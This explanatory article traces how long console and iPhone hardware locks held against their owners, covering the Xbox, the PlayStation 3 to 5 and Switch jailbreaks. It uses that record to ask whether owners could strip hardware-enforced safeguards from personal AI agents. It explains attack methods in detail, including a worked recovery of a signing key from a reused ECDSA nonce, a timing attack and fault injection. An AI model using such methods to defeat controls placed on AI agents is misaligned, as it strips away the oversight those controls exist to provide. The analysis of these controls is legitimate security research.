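# How Long Hardware Locks Hold Against Owners: The Record of Consoles and iPhones, and What It Says About Control of Personal AI Agents

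## What is a hardware lock, and when does it count as broken?

A hardware lock is a restriction anchored in a device's chip that lets the maker, not the owner, decide what software runs. Nintendo sold a console with an early one in 1985. Prado's *Breaking the console* describes how a chip in the console exchanged a coded sequence with a matching chip in every licensed cartridge. If the two fell out of step, the console reset itself about once a second. Today's consoles and iPhones carry far stronger locks. For more than twenty years, hobbyists have been removing such locks by methods known as jailbreaks, often to run homebrew (software written by hobbyists and not approved by the maker) and often to play copied games.

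The same technique could restrict an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for a person, such as sending email, making purchases or writing code. If the agent runs on a chip in its owner's home, the supplier might build that chip to accept only approved models, or to run them only with certain safeguards in place. Researchers have proposed features of this general kind for AI chips, called hardware-enabled mechanisms. Consoles and phones are the nearest thing to a long experiment on whether owners could remove such a limit, because their makers tried hard to keep owners out and the owners had the devices in their hands. The results are easy to misread because people mean very different things when they report that a console has been "hacked". Depending on the meaning, the same lock can be said to have lasted for years or for a day.

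### The owner as attacker

Most computer security protects a machine's owner from other people. The PlayStation researchers Specter and ChendoChap explain in Help Net Security's *Inside console security* that console makers mainly want to lock the system against its user, and worry less about attacks on the user's data. They do this for financial reasons. Microsoft, for example, lost money on each original Xbox and meant to earn it back on games. According to Steil's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, the company therefore built a single system to stop unlicensed software, including Linux and homebrew, as well as copied games.

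An iPhone owner has some reason to want the lock. MIT's *Case Study* (2023), a set of course notes on iPhone security, points out that the checks that stop an owner from installing a customised operating system also stop a criminal from tricking that owner into installing one with a back door. It is hard to think of a comparable reason for a console owner to want one.

An attacker who owns the device has advantages that a burglar or a remote hacker does not. Anderson (2020) writes in *Tamper Resistance* that if a computer cannot resist physical tampering, an attacker can simply change its software. Data centre operators protect their computers with walls, sensors and alarms, and banks keep a cash machine's computer in a safe. A console sits in its owner's home, where he can open it, solder wires to it, measure its power draw and interfere with its clock. He can buy another if it breaks, and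 he has no deadline and no guard watching him. He also needs to succeed only once, because other owners can often copy a published method.

Tony Chen, who worked on Xbox One security at Microsoft, said in his talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that the console's designers could not trust anything it read from flash storage, the hard drive or even its own working memory. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of the same talk, adds that they assumed an attacker on every pin of the processor. They trusted only what lay inside the processor, which was made with a 28-nanometre process, because altering features that small would cost too much.

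According to 3mdeb, Microsoft's standard was that an attack had to cost more than about ten games, or roughly $600. An ordinary owner should find it cheaper to buy games than to get around paying for them, even if some people can still break the lock. The figure depends entirely on what the lock protects, and something worth more than ten games would call for a higher one.

The cost of an attack also changes over time. In 1991 IBM sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and for a while that was a fair guide to who could afford which tools. Anderson calls it a bit dated now, since clever outsiders can rent the equipment of funded organisations. A focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and rebuild individual wires on a chip, rents for about a hundred dollars an hour, and people who know how to use one are harder to find than the machine.

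### How a locked device starts

Modern locks rely almost entirely on digital signatures. The maker generates a private key and a mathematically related public key. To sign a piece of software, the maker computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the software, but nobody can feasibly use it to produce a new signature or work out the private key. The device therefore needs to hold only the public key, which does not have to be secret, because an owner who reads it still cannot sign his own software.

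Older and cheaper schemes use the same key to make the check value and to verify it, so anyone who extracts the key from the device can forge approval for anything. Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues (2019) found such a scheme in the Switch's security processor and warn designers about this risk in *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security*.

Signatures let the maker build a chain of trust, a start-up sequence in which each piece of software checks the maker's signature on the next before running it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* sets out the sequence for the iPhone, and with the addition of a hypervisor it will do for consoles too:

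1. When the owner presses the power button, the processor runs the boot ROM. This is the first code a chip runs, fixed at manufacture and so impossible to correct by an update. It contains Apple's public key.
2. The boot ROM fetches the next program, the bootloader, from ordinary rewritable storage and checks its signature. If the check fails, the phone stops in a recovery state and the owner has to restore it from a computer.
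3. The bootloader checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program may do. Some consoles also start a hypervisor, a layer beneath the operating system that can restrict even the kernel.
4. The kernel, or a service working alongside it, checks each game or app before it runs.

On the Switch, the last check covers permissions as well as code. According to Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues, each program carries a list, signed by Nintendo, of the system services it may use. Even a genuine program can therefore have access to very little.

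The hypervisor matters because kernels are large and people keep finding flaws in them. Specter and ChendoChap say that on the PlayStation 4, most of the security model was in the kernel, and an attacker who controlled the kernel could patch it at will. The PlayStation 5 has a hypervisor that intercepts and rejects attempts to rewrite the kernel's code. Controlling the kernel is still useful to an attacker there, but it is no longer enough to defeat the console's security.

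Three further parts support the chain. The first is a key unique to each device, which limits what an attacker gains by taking one device apart. Anderson writes that pay-television subscriber cards often shared one secret key instead, so a pirate who broke a single card could make any number of counterfeits. A thief who breaks a bank card can loot only one account.

Memory encryption protects data as it moves between the processor and the memory chips, over connections that an owner can tap. The hardware researcher Andrew Huang tapped a different connection on the original Xbox. By Prado's account, he used custom circuitry to read the hidden start-up code as it passed unencrypted between two chips. If the processor encrypts whatever it sends to memory, someone tapping the connection can't read it. Some designs also store a hash of the memory's contents so that the processor can detect changes.

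Fuses prevent a return to older software. A fuse is a tiny element in the chip that permanently changes state when burned. An update can burn a fuse, and the start-up code then won't run any version built for fewer burned fuses. Without fuses, an owner could undo any security update by reinstalling the previous version, with its known flaws.

Makers adopted these parts piecemeal. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan et al., 2010) compared the original Xbox, the Wii, the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3. All four had a boot ROM and public-key cryptography, but only two had a hypervisor, only one encrypted its memory, and only one had fuses to prevent downgrading. The Xbox 360 had the fuses, according to *Modern Game Console Exploitation* (DeBusschere and McCambridge, 2012).

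A signature proves where software came from, but not that it is free of mistakes. The best-known attack on the Wii used a genuine, correctly signed Zelda game. According to Prado, hobbyists prepared a saved game in which the hero's horse had a name far too long for the space the programmers had set aside. When the game loaded the file, the excess overwrote neighbouring memory and the console began to run the hobbyists' code, even though every signature check had worked as Nintendo intended.

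### Flaws an update can correct, and flaws it cannot

What the maker can do about a flaw depends on where it is in the chain. Everything after the boot ROM is in rewritable storage, so the maker can sign and send out a corrected version. Prado's example is the PlayStation 4. The well-known attacks on it exploited flaws in software such as the web browser, the network code and the kernel, and Sony fixed those flaws with updates.

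An update helps only if the owner installs it, and an owner who wants a jailbreak has good reason not to. Makers therefore penalize owners who don't update. According to DeBusschere and McCambridge, they usually do this by banning altered consoles from online services and requiring current system software for new games. The flaw remains on the old console, but its owner has to choose between the jailbreak and access to online services and new games.

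The maker has no such remedy for a flaw in the boot ROM. An attacker who compromises the boot ROM controls the rest of the start-up, as *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) explains in its account of the Switch. Neither Nintendo nor the chip's maker, Nvidia, could correct the code in consoles that had already left the factory, so Nintendo had to wait for a revised chip. Apple's chips have had boot ROM flaws too. One called checkm8, made public in 2019, affects phones with A5 to A11 chips, starting with the iPhone 4S. CERT/CC, a centre that catalogues security flaws, states that no firmware update can patch it. In June 2026 researchers published another flaw, this time in the A12 and A13 chips. Paganini (2026) expects it to last as long as the devices do, in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*.

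Makers therefore keep the boot ROM small. The one in the Xbox One holds only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, and Microsoft reviewed it heavily. An attacker eventually got past it by fault injection, disturbing a chip's power, clock or reset line so that the chip skips or garbles a security check.

A boot ROM flaw is uncorrectable only in devices already sold, and their share of the devices in use falls as the maker ships new hardware. Such a flaw also does not always let the owner change the device permanently. According to the MIT notes, the jailbreak for iPhones with the checkm8 flaw did not remove the signature check altogether, so the owner had to run the exploit again at every start. Hobbyists call this a tethered jailbreak.

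### Four events that people call a break

Time to break, the time from a device's release to a breach, means little until one says which breach. At least four different events go by the name:

1. **First code.** Somebody runs unapproved code inside one ordinary program. The flaw that allows it is a userland exploit, and it brings no control of the system.
2. **Full control.** Somebody's code runs at the level that decides what all other software may do. That is the kernel on a simple device, the hypervisor where there is one, or the boot ROM.
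3. **Usable tool.** Somebody publishes a jailbreak that an ordinary owner can carry out by following directions.
4. **Current tool.** A public jailbreak works on the hardware now in the shops with the latest software installed.

On some devices the first two events coincide. Prado notes that games on the original Xbox ran with kernel privileges, so one flawed game was enough to compromise the whole machine. Later designs separated the two events. The first public homebrew on the Switch ran inside the small browser that displays Wi-Fi login pages, and Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues recall that it had little memory and few permissions there. Hobbyists who wanted to run emulators or large games needed much deeper access to the system.

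An exploit can also give full control of a device without being a tool that most owners can use. When checkm8 appeared, it let anyone holding an affected iPhone run code of their choice in the boot ROM. But Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) notes that the release left out, among other things, start-up code that a finished jailbreak needs. Researchers could use the exploit at once, but most owners couldn't until others had built a tool around it.

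Unlike the rest, the current tool can be lost again. First code is a one-time event, so a date is enough to record it. A tool that works on current software may stop working with next week's update and come back a year later, so the record also needs to show how long each opening lasted.

The best-known attempt to measure the record mixes these events together. In 2007 Michael Steil, who had worked on putting Linux on the Xbox, showed a table of locked devices and how long each took to break, and he updated it in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010). The iPhone took 11 days, the Xbox four months, the Xbox 360 twelve months and the PlayStation 3 four years. Steil concluded that every popular locked system ends up running software its maker did not approve. In the comments, one reader complained that the table listed the equivalent of a trick in a Word document alongside control of an entire operating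 system. Another pointed out that the earliest Xbox 360 hack altered only the disc drive, and that homebrew became practical on the console only in late 2009 or early 2010, and then on a limited number of machines. Counting from launch to practical homebrew would change the Xbox 360's figure from twelve months to about four years.

The disc-drive hack is hard to place in any such table because it is not one of the four events. A copied game is still the publisher's signed code, so an owner can defeat copy protection completely without running any unapproved software. Control over which software runs is the part that matters for limits on AI agents.

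The starting date can be as debatable as the end date. In December 2010, Bushing and colleagues presented Steil's table, then changed the PlayStation 3's figure from four years to twelve months for the same hack. Sony had originally let owners install Linux, but dropped the option from new models in September 2009. Bushing and colleagues counted from then, on the theory that few people had bothered to attack the lock while they could already run Linux.

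Which event counts as breaking the lock depends on the harm one fears. A supplier who wants limits to hold across millions of agents can tolerate a few experts gaining full control of their own machines, as long as this doesn't lead to a tool that other owners can use. If a single unrestricted agent could do serious harm, the lock has failed once one person gains full control.

The Switch 2's lock lasted one day if running any unauthorized code counts as breaking it, but much longer if breaking it requires full control. Nintendo released the console in June 2025. Morales's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* reported that the developer David Buchanan had used a userland exploit to draw a checkerboard on its screen a day after release. He had no access to the kernel, so he did not have full control, and he said the exploit had no practical use. He could not prove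 that he wasn't just playing a YouTube video, but other developers confirmed that the flaw was real. Owners waited about sixteen months for a public jailbreak, which Hajhamid released in *jailbreaking the switch 2* (2026) for the software then current. TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026) found that only people who had already bought one particular program could use it. Nintendo had apparently patched it by November 10, according to Doolan's *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (2026).

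## How long did the PlayStation's locks hold?

The PlayStation 5's lock has held up much better than the PlayStation 3's, although a jailbreak for it came out sooner. The PlayStation 3 was on sale for almost four years before ordinary owners could get a jailbreak, but within months hackers had worked out how to sign any software they liked for every PlayStation 3 Sony had sold. Hobbyists published a PlayStation 5 jailbreak less than two years after the console's release, yet six years after release there was still no confirmed public jailbreak for its latest software.

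### The PlayStation 3 and its Linux option

When Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006, owners could install Linux through an option called OtherOS. A hypervisor ran beneath Linux and blocked its access to some of the hardware, including 3D graphics, and owners had no control over the part of the system that ran games. Because Sony let owners run their own code from the first day, the date they first did so is a poor measure of how long this console's locks held.

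In January 2010 the American hacker George Hotz attacked the hypervisor from Linux. Bushing and colleagues describe a glitching attack, a form of fault injection, on the console's memory. It let his Linux kernel alter a table that controls access to memory, and he used that table to reach the hypervisor. Hackers could now study the hypervisor, but the break was only partial because Sony's keys stayed in an isolated part of the processor. Anyone repeating the attack also had to interfere with the memory electrically, which few people would do to play a copied game.

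Sony had already left Linux out of the slimmer 2009 model, and after Hotz's attack it removed the option from older consoles too. Sony had advertised the feature, and GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reports that some owners started a class action in the United States and that Amazon reportedly gave some buyers partial refunds. The removal also angered people with the skills to attack the console, though whether it caused the later attacks is debatable.

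The first jailbreak for ordinary owners, PSJailbreak, appeared in August 2010 as a USB dongle. It imitated a USB hub with several devices attached and sent the kernel inconsistent descriptions of them, which corrupted the kernel's memory and caused the kernel to run code from the dongle. Owners only had to plug in the dongle, and other people soon copied it.

Bushing and colleagues blame two design decisions for the damage. The kernel did not separate writable memory from memory that could run as code, so almost any flaw of this kind let an attacker run code there. The hypervisor never checked whether that code came from Sony. Hackers could therefore alter the kernel to start copied games from the hard drive without breaking the hypervisor or the isolated part of the processor, because neither stopped an altered kernel from running those games.

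Sony fixed the flaw in system software 3.50, but hackers found a way to return to the older version. A special USB device could put the console into service mode, and the console recognised the device by a secret key they shared. Hackers extracted that key, and with a leaked service program they could then reinstall the vulnerable software, because the PlayStation 3 had no fuses to block downgrades.

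Bushing and colleagues used the same opening to bring Linux back. Their program AsbestOS replaced Sony's kernel in memory, worked even on the slim model, and let them control the console from another computer while they experimented. They discovered that a hacker who controlled the kernel could read Sony's encrypted code without having the keys, by handing any encrypted program to the isolated part of the processor and getting it back decrypted.

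They also got the keys, through a flaw in one of the loaders, the small programs that ran in that isolated part. The loader copied in Sony's list of revoked software without checking its stated length, so an overlong list could overwrite the loader's own code. Sony could neither update nor revoke the earliest stages of the chain of trust, so Bushing and colleagues considered the chain broken for every console already sold.

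These were decryption keys, however. Hackers could use them to read and reverse-engineer Sony's software, but signing their own software required the private key.

### The number Sony used twice

On December 29, 2010, at a hackers' congress in Germany, bushing and colleagues in the group fail0verflow showed how to calculate that private key using only signatures that Sony had already published.

The PlayStation 3 used a signature method called ECDSA. The signer starts with the hash of the software, *h*, and the private key, *d*. For each signature he also picks a secret random number, *k*. From *k* and some public values he calculates a number *r*. The signature consists of *r* and a second number, *s*:

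s = (h + r·d) / k mod n

Here *n* is a large public number, and "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. Division works a little differently in this arithmetic, but the rules of ordinary algebra still apply.

Anyone can see *r*, *s*, *h* and *n*, but *k* and *d* are unknown, and a single equation is not enough to find both. A second signature adds a second equation, but if the signer picks a fresh *k* each time, each new signature also adds another unknown, so an outsider always has one more unknown than equations.

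If the signer uses the same *k* twice, there are two equations and still only two unknowns. Multiplying each equation by *k* gives:

s1·k = h1 + r·d

s2·k = h2 + r·d

The term containing the private key is the same in both lines, so it disappears when one line is subtracted from the other. That leaves (s1 − s2)·k = h1 − h2, and therefore:

k = (h1 − h2) / (s1 − s2) mod n

With *k* known, the first equation gives the private key:

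d = (s1·k − h1) / r mod n

Recovering the private key takes little work, as an example with small numbers shows. Suppose n = 17 and two signatures both have r = 7. The first program has the hash h1 = 4 and the signature s1 = 13, and the second has h2 = 10 and s2 = 15. Then k = (4 − 10) / (13 − 15) = (−6) / (−2) = 3, and the private key is d = (13·3 − 4) / 7 = 35 / 7 = 5. Putting k and d back into the original formula gives (4 + 35) / 3 = 13 and (10 + 35) / 3 = 15, which match the two signatures.

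Now the attacker can sign anything. For a program of his own with the hash 1, he calculates (1 + 7·5) / 3 = 12 and attaches the pair 7 and 12. The console cannot distinguish this from a signature made by Sony. In practice *n* is far too large for anyone to guess *k* or *d*, but the subtraction also works with large numbers.

The mistake is also easy to spot. Since *r* depends only on *k* and public values, a repeated *k* produces a repeated *r*, which anyone can see by comparing two signatures. Bushing and colleagues contrasted Sony's practice with their own code for the Homebrew Channel, a program that starts homebrew on the Wii. Their code drew a new random number for every signature.

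Sony made this error when it signed its software, and the console checked signatures as designed, so the error was very hard to repair. Sony could have switched to a new key, but every existing game carried a signature made with the old one. According to GamesIndustry.biz, the overhaul needed to secure the system again would have made earlier software unplayable. Sony could have drawn up a list of approved older software instead, but that would have been a huge job, and hackers could have edited the list. Sony sued Hotz the next month, but the method remained public.

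GamesIndustry.biz says the PlayStation 3 went unbroken for four years, which is right only if one counts up to this talk. Hotz reached the hypervisor after a little over three years, and the dongle let ordinary owners jailbreak the console about four months before the talk. However, Sony could block the dongle with an update, whereas the signature failure let hackers write their own versions of the system software.

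### The PlayStation 4

Nobody is known to have found a comparable mistake in the PlayStation 4, which Sony released in 2013. Hackers had to look for software flaws instead, and Sony could fix those.

The console's kernel came from FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. According to the security site ironPeak, Sony stripped FreeBSD down and modified it heavily but kept some decades-old networking code, including a driver later found to have a flaw. A typical jailbreak used three flaws. The first, in the web browser, let hackers run code with few permissions, the second got them out of the browser's confinement, and the third gave them control of the kernel.

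The fail0verflow group was early with the PlayStation 4 too, demonstrating Linux on the console. *The First PS4 Kernel Exploit* later explained how the group had got from the browser to the kernel. To study the kernel, the group had first intercepted traffic on a connection inside the console and copied out version 1.01. That took skill and special equipment, but once the group knew the kernel's flaws, it could attack through software alone. By the time it published the details, Sony had fixed those flaws and added further defences.

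The first public PlayStation 4 jailbreaks covered version 1.76, in 2016, and version 4.05, in December 2017. Another, in December 2021, used the USB port and worked on version 9.00. Lara (2021) noted in *Latest PS4 Jailbreak Method May Eventually Lead to PS5 Jailbreak* that, unlike the PlayStation 3's jailbreak, it did not allow custom system software. Without Sony's signing key, hackers could take over a running PlayStation 4 but could not make it start up with their own software. In May 2025 an exploit called Lapse extended the range of vulnerable versions to 12.02, according to *PS5/PS4 “Lapse” Kernel exploit released* (2025).

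A PlayStation 4 owner's chances of jailbreaking the console therefore depended mostly on which version of the system software was installed. An owner who kept an old version could wait for a jailbreak, but one who updated had to hope that someone would find a new flaw. The same is true of the PlayStation 5, which has one more layer of security to get through.

### The PlayStation 5: kernel first, hypervisor much later

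The first public kernel exploit for the PlayStation 5 came out on October 3, 2022, not quite two years after the console. According to Press Start (2022), the hacker TheFloW had disclosed the underlying flaw on September 21 through HackerOne, the company that handles Sony's bug bounties, and the same flaw had apparently existed on the PlayStation 4 before the PlayStation 5 was released. Sony carried the flaw over to the new console when it reused its old software.

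*Released! PS5 Kernel exploit + Webkit vulnerability for Firmware 4.03* (2022) reports that SpecterDev's version of the exploit began with a flaw in the browser engine and was written for software version 4.03. It did not work on higher versions, which lacked the browser flaw. XDA Developers' *PlayStation 5 jailbreak for older firmware released* called it experimental and said it still needed a lot of work to make it stable. *PS5 Kernel exploit backported* (2022) records that ten days later ChendoChap released an implementation for versions 3.00 to 4.51, which also needed more testing.

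In September 2024, FreeBSD's developers announced a serious flaw in their operating system that also affected the PlayStation 5. *PS5 Kernel exploit* (2024) reports that Sony had apparently patched it in version 8.00, and that several hackers had apparently been using it before the announcement. The public record of jailbreaks therefore probably lags behind what the best hackers can do in private. In May 2025, the Lapse exploit worked on the PlayStation 5 up to version 10.01.

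All of these gave control of the kernel but left the hypervisor in place. SpecterDev published the first exploit against the hypervisor, Byepervisor, in October 2024. It worked only on system software versions beginning with 1 or 2, the console's earliest, according to *PS5* (2024), a post on the hacking site Wololo. Full control of a PlayStation 5 thus took almost four years, and was available only to people who had hardly ever updated their consoles.

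On December 31, 2025, somebody published what appeared to be the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys. News reports correctly called the leak unpatchable, since the keys are burned into the processor, but the keys do not jailbreak a console by themselves. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explains that a hacker could use them to decrypt the bootloader, study how the console starts and look for flaws there. They are not the private key with which Sony signs its software, so the leak was much less serious than the 2010 break. They resemble the decryption keys that fail0verflow had before it noticed the repeated number. Sony can put different keys in new chips, but the consoles already sold will keep the old ones unless Sony recalls them, which the article describes as unlikely.

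The largest public release was a jailbreak called Relapse, on September 29, 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель* that the developer Nathan Fargo published it for firmware versions 7.00 to 13.60 and that it combined flaws in the browser engine and the kernel. It covered both the standard PlayStation 5 and the PlayStation 5 Pro, although Connor (2026) relayed warnings about its stability in *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked*.

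TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reports that the Relapse jailbreak could open a console to homebrew in less than a minute and that most consoles then in shops had vulnerable software. People were already using it to play new games without paying, including *Marvel's Wolverine*, which had come out two weeks earlier. Relapse was the widest-reaching jailbreak in the PS5's history, but owners who had installed version 14.00, which Sony had released about two weeks before, could not use it.

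A hypervisor exploit followed in October. *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif* (Matteo, 2026) describes Byepervisor Reborn, which uses a weakness in how the console moves between power states. It gives complete access to the hypervisor's memory and makes it easier to run Linux. It works on version 13.60 and below, an advance over earlier hypervisor exploits, which worked only on very old software. Sony had already fixed the weakness in version 14.10.

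### Six versions in under three months

Between mid-September and December 3, 2026, Sony released six versions of the PlayStation 5's software. Hackers showed some kind of progress on several of them within hours or weeks, and headline writers often treated this as a jailbreak.

Version 14.10 came out on October 1. On October 19, a developer called Gezine posted a video of a console running that version and opening a hidden settings menu that Sony reserves for software testing. *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) described this as an apparent kernel exploit. Antipov more cautiously said the menu showed that Gezine had interfered with the system, but not that he had full control, and that the older way around the hypervisor no longer worked on 14.10. Gezine had not released a tool, and nobody had independently reproduced the result.

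Sony released firmware 14.20 two days after the video. PlayGround.ru's *Новая прошивка PS5 14.20 продержалась всего восемь часов* said in its headline that the firmware lasted only eight hours, because by then a developer called master_s9 had shown code running on it. Harper (2026), in *Sony Patches PS5 Again*, pointed out that this was a userland exploit. A day later, Matteo (2026), in *Une brèche découverte sur le firmware 14.20 de la PS5*, still found no confirmed public jailbreak, only a possible way in.

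VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) dates version 14.22 to November 2, 14.23 to November 18 and 14.40 to December 3. In late November, a hacker called Jordy warned owners not to update past 14.23 if they wanted a jailbreak. According to GamesRadar+'s *New PS5 system update arrives days after hacker teases new jailbreak*, Jordy said the work for 14.23 was "completely done" but had not released it.

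| Version | Released in 2026 | Time until Sony replaced it | What hackers reported or showed | Confirmed public jailbreak while it was current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.00 | Mid-September | About two weeks | A hypervisor flaw, known privately | None |
| 14.10 | October 1 | 20 days | Hidden menu on video after 18 days | None |
| 14.20 | October 21 | 12 days | Userland code after about eight hours | None |
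| 14.22 | November 2 | 16 days | – | None |
| 14.23 | November 18 | 15 days | Claim of a finished but unreleased jailbreak | None |
| 14.40 | December 3 | Still current on December 5 | – | None |

Version 14.20 lasted eight hours when measured by first code, but no usable tool appeared during the twelve days it was the current version. An owner who saw the headlines in October and looked for a jailbreak for his up-to-date console would not have found one.

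Sony now updates the software every two or three weeks, which probably helps the locks hold. Hackers have to find several flaws that work together, get the attack to work reliably and publish it. If an update fixes even one of those flaws, they have to find another.

### How Sony replies

Sony's most effective penalty for skipping an update is probably keeping owners from playing new games that require the latest software. *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out on November 19, 2026. *Sony says this PS5 update is mandatory* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Sony told players to install that week's update before playing the game. The update was about a gigabyte and contained security fixes, but Sony did not mention any changes specific to the game.

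*Marvel's Wolverine* shows why the timing matters. According to *Najnowszy jailbreak dla PS5 pozwoli odpalić piracką kopię Wolverina* (Wedelek, 2026), the game could apparently run on version 13.40, while one of its updates needed 13.60. Relapse covered both, so owners of jailbroken consoles could play a major new release. For *Grand Theft Auto VI*, Sony required software that it had released only the day before, and hackers had no public tool for it. VGC presumes that the series of updates was meant to prevent piracy of that game in particular.

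Sony also pays hackers to report flaws, offering up to $50,000 for a critical one, according to LevelUp's *Mientras escena jailbreak de PlayStation 5 crece rápidamente* (2026). This gives hackers a reason to tell Sony rather than the public, but only if they are the first to report the flaw. According to Parreno's *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (2026), Jordy reported two memory flaws through HackerOne in September 2026 and learned that others had already reported them. With no bounty available, Jordy instead announced a public release for version 13.60.

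Jordy earned the full $50,000 for a different report, on a hypervisor flaw in versions 13.60 to 14.00 that Jordy had found with the help of generative AI. 3DM's *黑客借助生成式AI发现PS5漏洞 上报索尼获5万美元奖金* (2026) says that Andy Nguyen, the Google security engineer known as TheFloW, had reportedly found the flaw earlier and was keeping it quiet so that he could extend Linux support to more consoles. Jordy had at first agreed not to report it, but after another researcher found it too, Jordy decided to collect the bounty before somebody else did, also citing family pressure and a mother's serious illness. Sony fixed the flaw, and LevelUp reports that Nguyen stopped his Linux project.

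Some of the people who lost out did not plan to pirate anything. 3DM describes owners who hoped the flaw would stay secret until November, so that they could install the software that *Grand Theft Auto VI* required, buy the game and still run Linux on the same console. After Jordy's report, they had to choose between keeping Linux on an offline console and updating.

Sony uses lawyers as well as engineers. Harper reports that in October, Overdrive, a copy of the PlayStation Store that offered full games for free, closed within 24 hours after a legal demand. The closure removed one source of copied games but left the jailbroken consoles unchanged.

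Jordy stayed interested in the console after the bounty for the hypervisor flaw. GamesRadar+ quotes Jordy as planning to release the 14.23 jailbreak once Sony patched the flaws behind it, or on January 1, 2027 if they were still open. When version 14.40 appeared on December 3, Jordy had not yet checked whether it fixed the flaws.

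## Why did the Xbox 360 fall in about a year and the Xbox One last twelve?

Hackers beat the Xbox 360 mostly by interfering with its hardware, and Microsoft designed the Xbox One to withstand such attacks. Weak demand for a jailbreak probably also helped the Xbox One last longer. But the one-year and twelve-year figures refer to different kinds of breach. After about a year, hackers had found a flaw that let them run any software on some Xbox 360s. One researcher had taken full control of an early Xbox One after twelve years, but ordinary owners still had no jailbreak they could use.

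### One key for every Xbox

Microsoft released the original Xbox in November 2001. *Keeping Secrets In Hardware* (Huang, 2002) estimated that the company lost $100 to $200 on each console and had to sell each buyer about twenty games, worth more than $1,000, to break even.

Microsoft had hidden the first start-up code in a support chip, together with a secret key for decrypting the next program. Hackers realised the hidden code existed when they altered parts of the visible start-up code and the console ran as before. The hidden code had to travel across the circuit board to reach the processor, so Huang looked for a place to intercept it. Some connections had too many wires to tap, so he chose one with fewer wires, though it was very fast. He built a small board to record its traffic and pieced together the hidden code and the key. He estimated that a board designed for the job from scratch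 would cost $50 to $100.

Every original Xbox used the same key, so someone had to extract it only once. Anyone with the key could then encrypt their own start-up software, and the console would accept it. Steil's table of broken devices lists the Xbox as broken after four months.

Hackers did not strictly need the key. The console set up its hardware from a list of commands that Microsoft had neither encrypted nor signed, so an attacker could rewrite it. The 512 bytes of hidden code also contained mistakes. Coding Horror's *How to fit three bugs in 512 bytes of security code* takes its title from Steil's account of them.

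Huang suggested moving the first start-up code into the processor, where it would be extremely difficult to tap or override. He noted that an attacker might then disturb the processor's supply voltage. Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One that way 24 years later.

### The Xbox 360's strong software and exposed hardware

The Xbox 360, released in November 2005, stored its first start-up code inside the processor, encrypted its memory and used a separate key for each console. But DeBusschere and McCambridge point out that the console was more open to attacks on its hardware because hardware security costs more than software security.

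Hackers started with the Xbox 360's disc drive. Almost immediately, they rewrote the drive's software so that the console accepted copied discs, but it still couldn't run Linux or homebrew.

The break that Steil counted came in late 2006, about a year after the console's release. The game *King Kong* could write the output of its graphics code directly into memory, and hackers used this to reach a flaw in the hypervisor. The hypervisor was supposed to reject any request with a number above a certain limit, but it checked only the lower 32 bits of the 64-bit number and then used all 64. A guard told to refuse any pass numbered above 100 would make the same mistake if he read only the last four digits and let in pass 70042 because he saw it as 42.

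This gave hackers full control, but only on two versions of the system software, and at first an owner had to start the *King Kong* disc every time. Hackers later triggered the same flaw through test connections on the circuit board, without the disc. This method made homebrew practical in 2009 and 2010.

An owner who had already updated needed to go back to a vulnerable version, but the console's fuses prevented that. He could get around the fuses with his console's own key, but he could read that key only by running the exploit. Hackers solved this problem by timing the console's rejections. To approve an older version, the console compared a 16-byte check value with the correct one, byte by byte, and stopped at the first mismatch, so a correct byte delayed the rejection by about 2,200 microseconds. An attacker could try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one that took longest,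 and go on to the next byte. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, while guessing all 16 bytes at once could take 256 to the power of 16, a number with 39 digits.

After Microsoft dealt with the timing attack, about three years passed without another major exploit. In 2011, a hacker known as GliGli tried fault injection, which most of the community had thought too difficult or expensive. On the older models, he slowed the processor to 1/128 of its normal speed and sent a brief pulse down its reset line at the moment of a security check, which made it accept software it should have rejected. Hackers adapted the attack to the newer slim model, whose processor they could not slow in the same way. Owners had to fit a modchip, a small circuit inside a device that defeats its lock, but they no longer needed an old version of the software.

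The hypervisor held up well. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* calls it one of the most secure pieces of code Microsoft has ever written and counts only one earlier software bug, probably introduced by the compiler, the program that translated the source code into machine code. The writer had searched the hypervisor for years without success, and returned after seven years as a professional security engineer to find another way through. In October 2026 the developer Grimdoomer released Peer Pressure, a persistent jailbreak that requires only software. According to *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026), it gets past the hypervisor by exploiting delays in the mechanical hard drive.

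For most of the Xbox 360's life, hackers got in through the disc drive, the test connections, the clock and the reset line. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) reviewed attacks on circuit boards, including console modchips, and traced them to implementation errors and the overall security architecture. Microsoft could change both in its next console, besides adding more tamper-proofing.

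### What Microsoft changed in the Xbox One

Tony Chen had worked on Xbox Live since 2000. According to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*, he moved to preventing piracy and cheating in 2011 and worked with the company's hardware team and the chip maker AMD on the Xbox One, which went on sale in November 2013.

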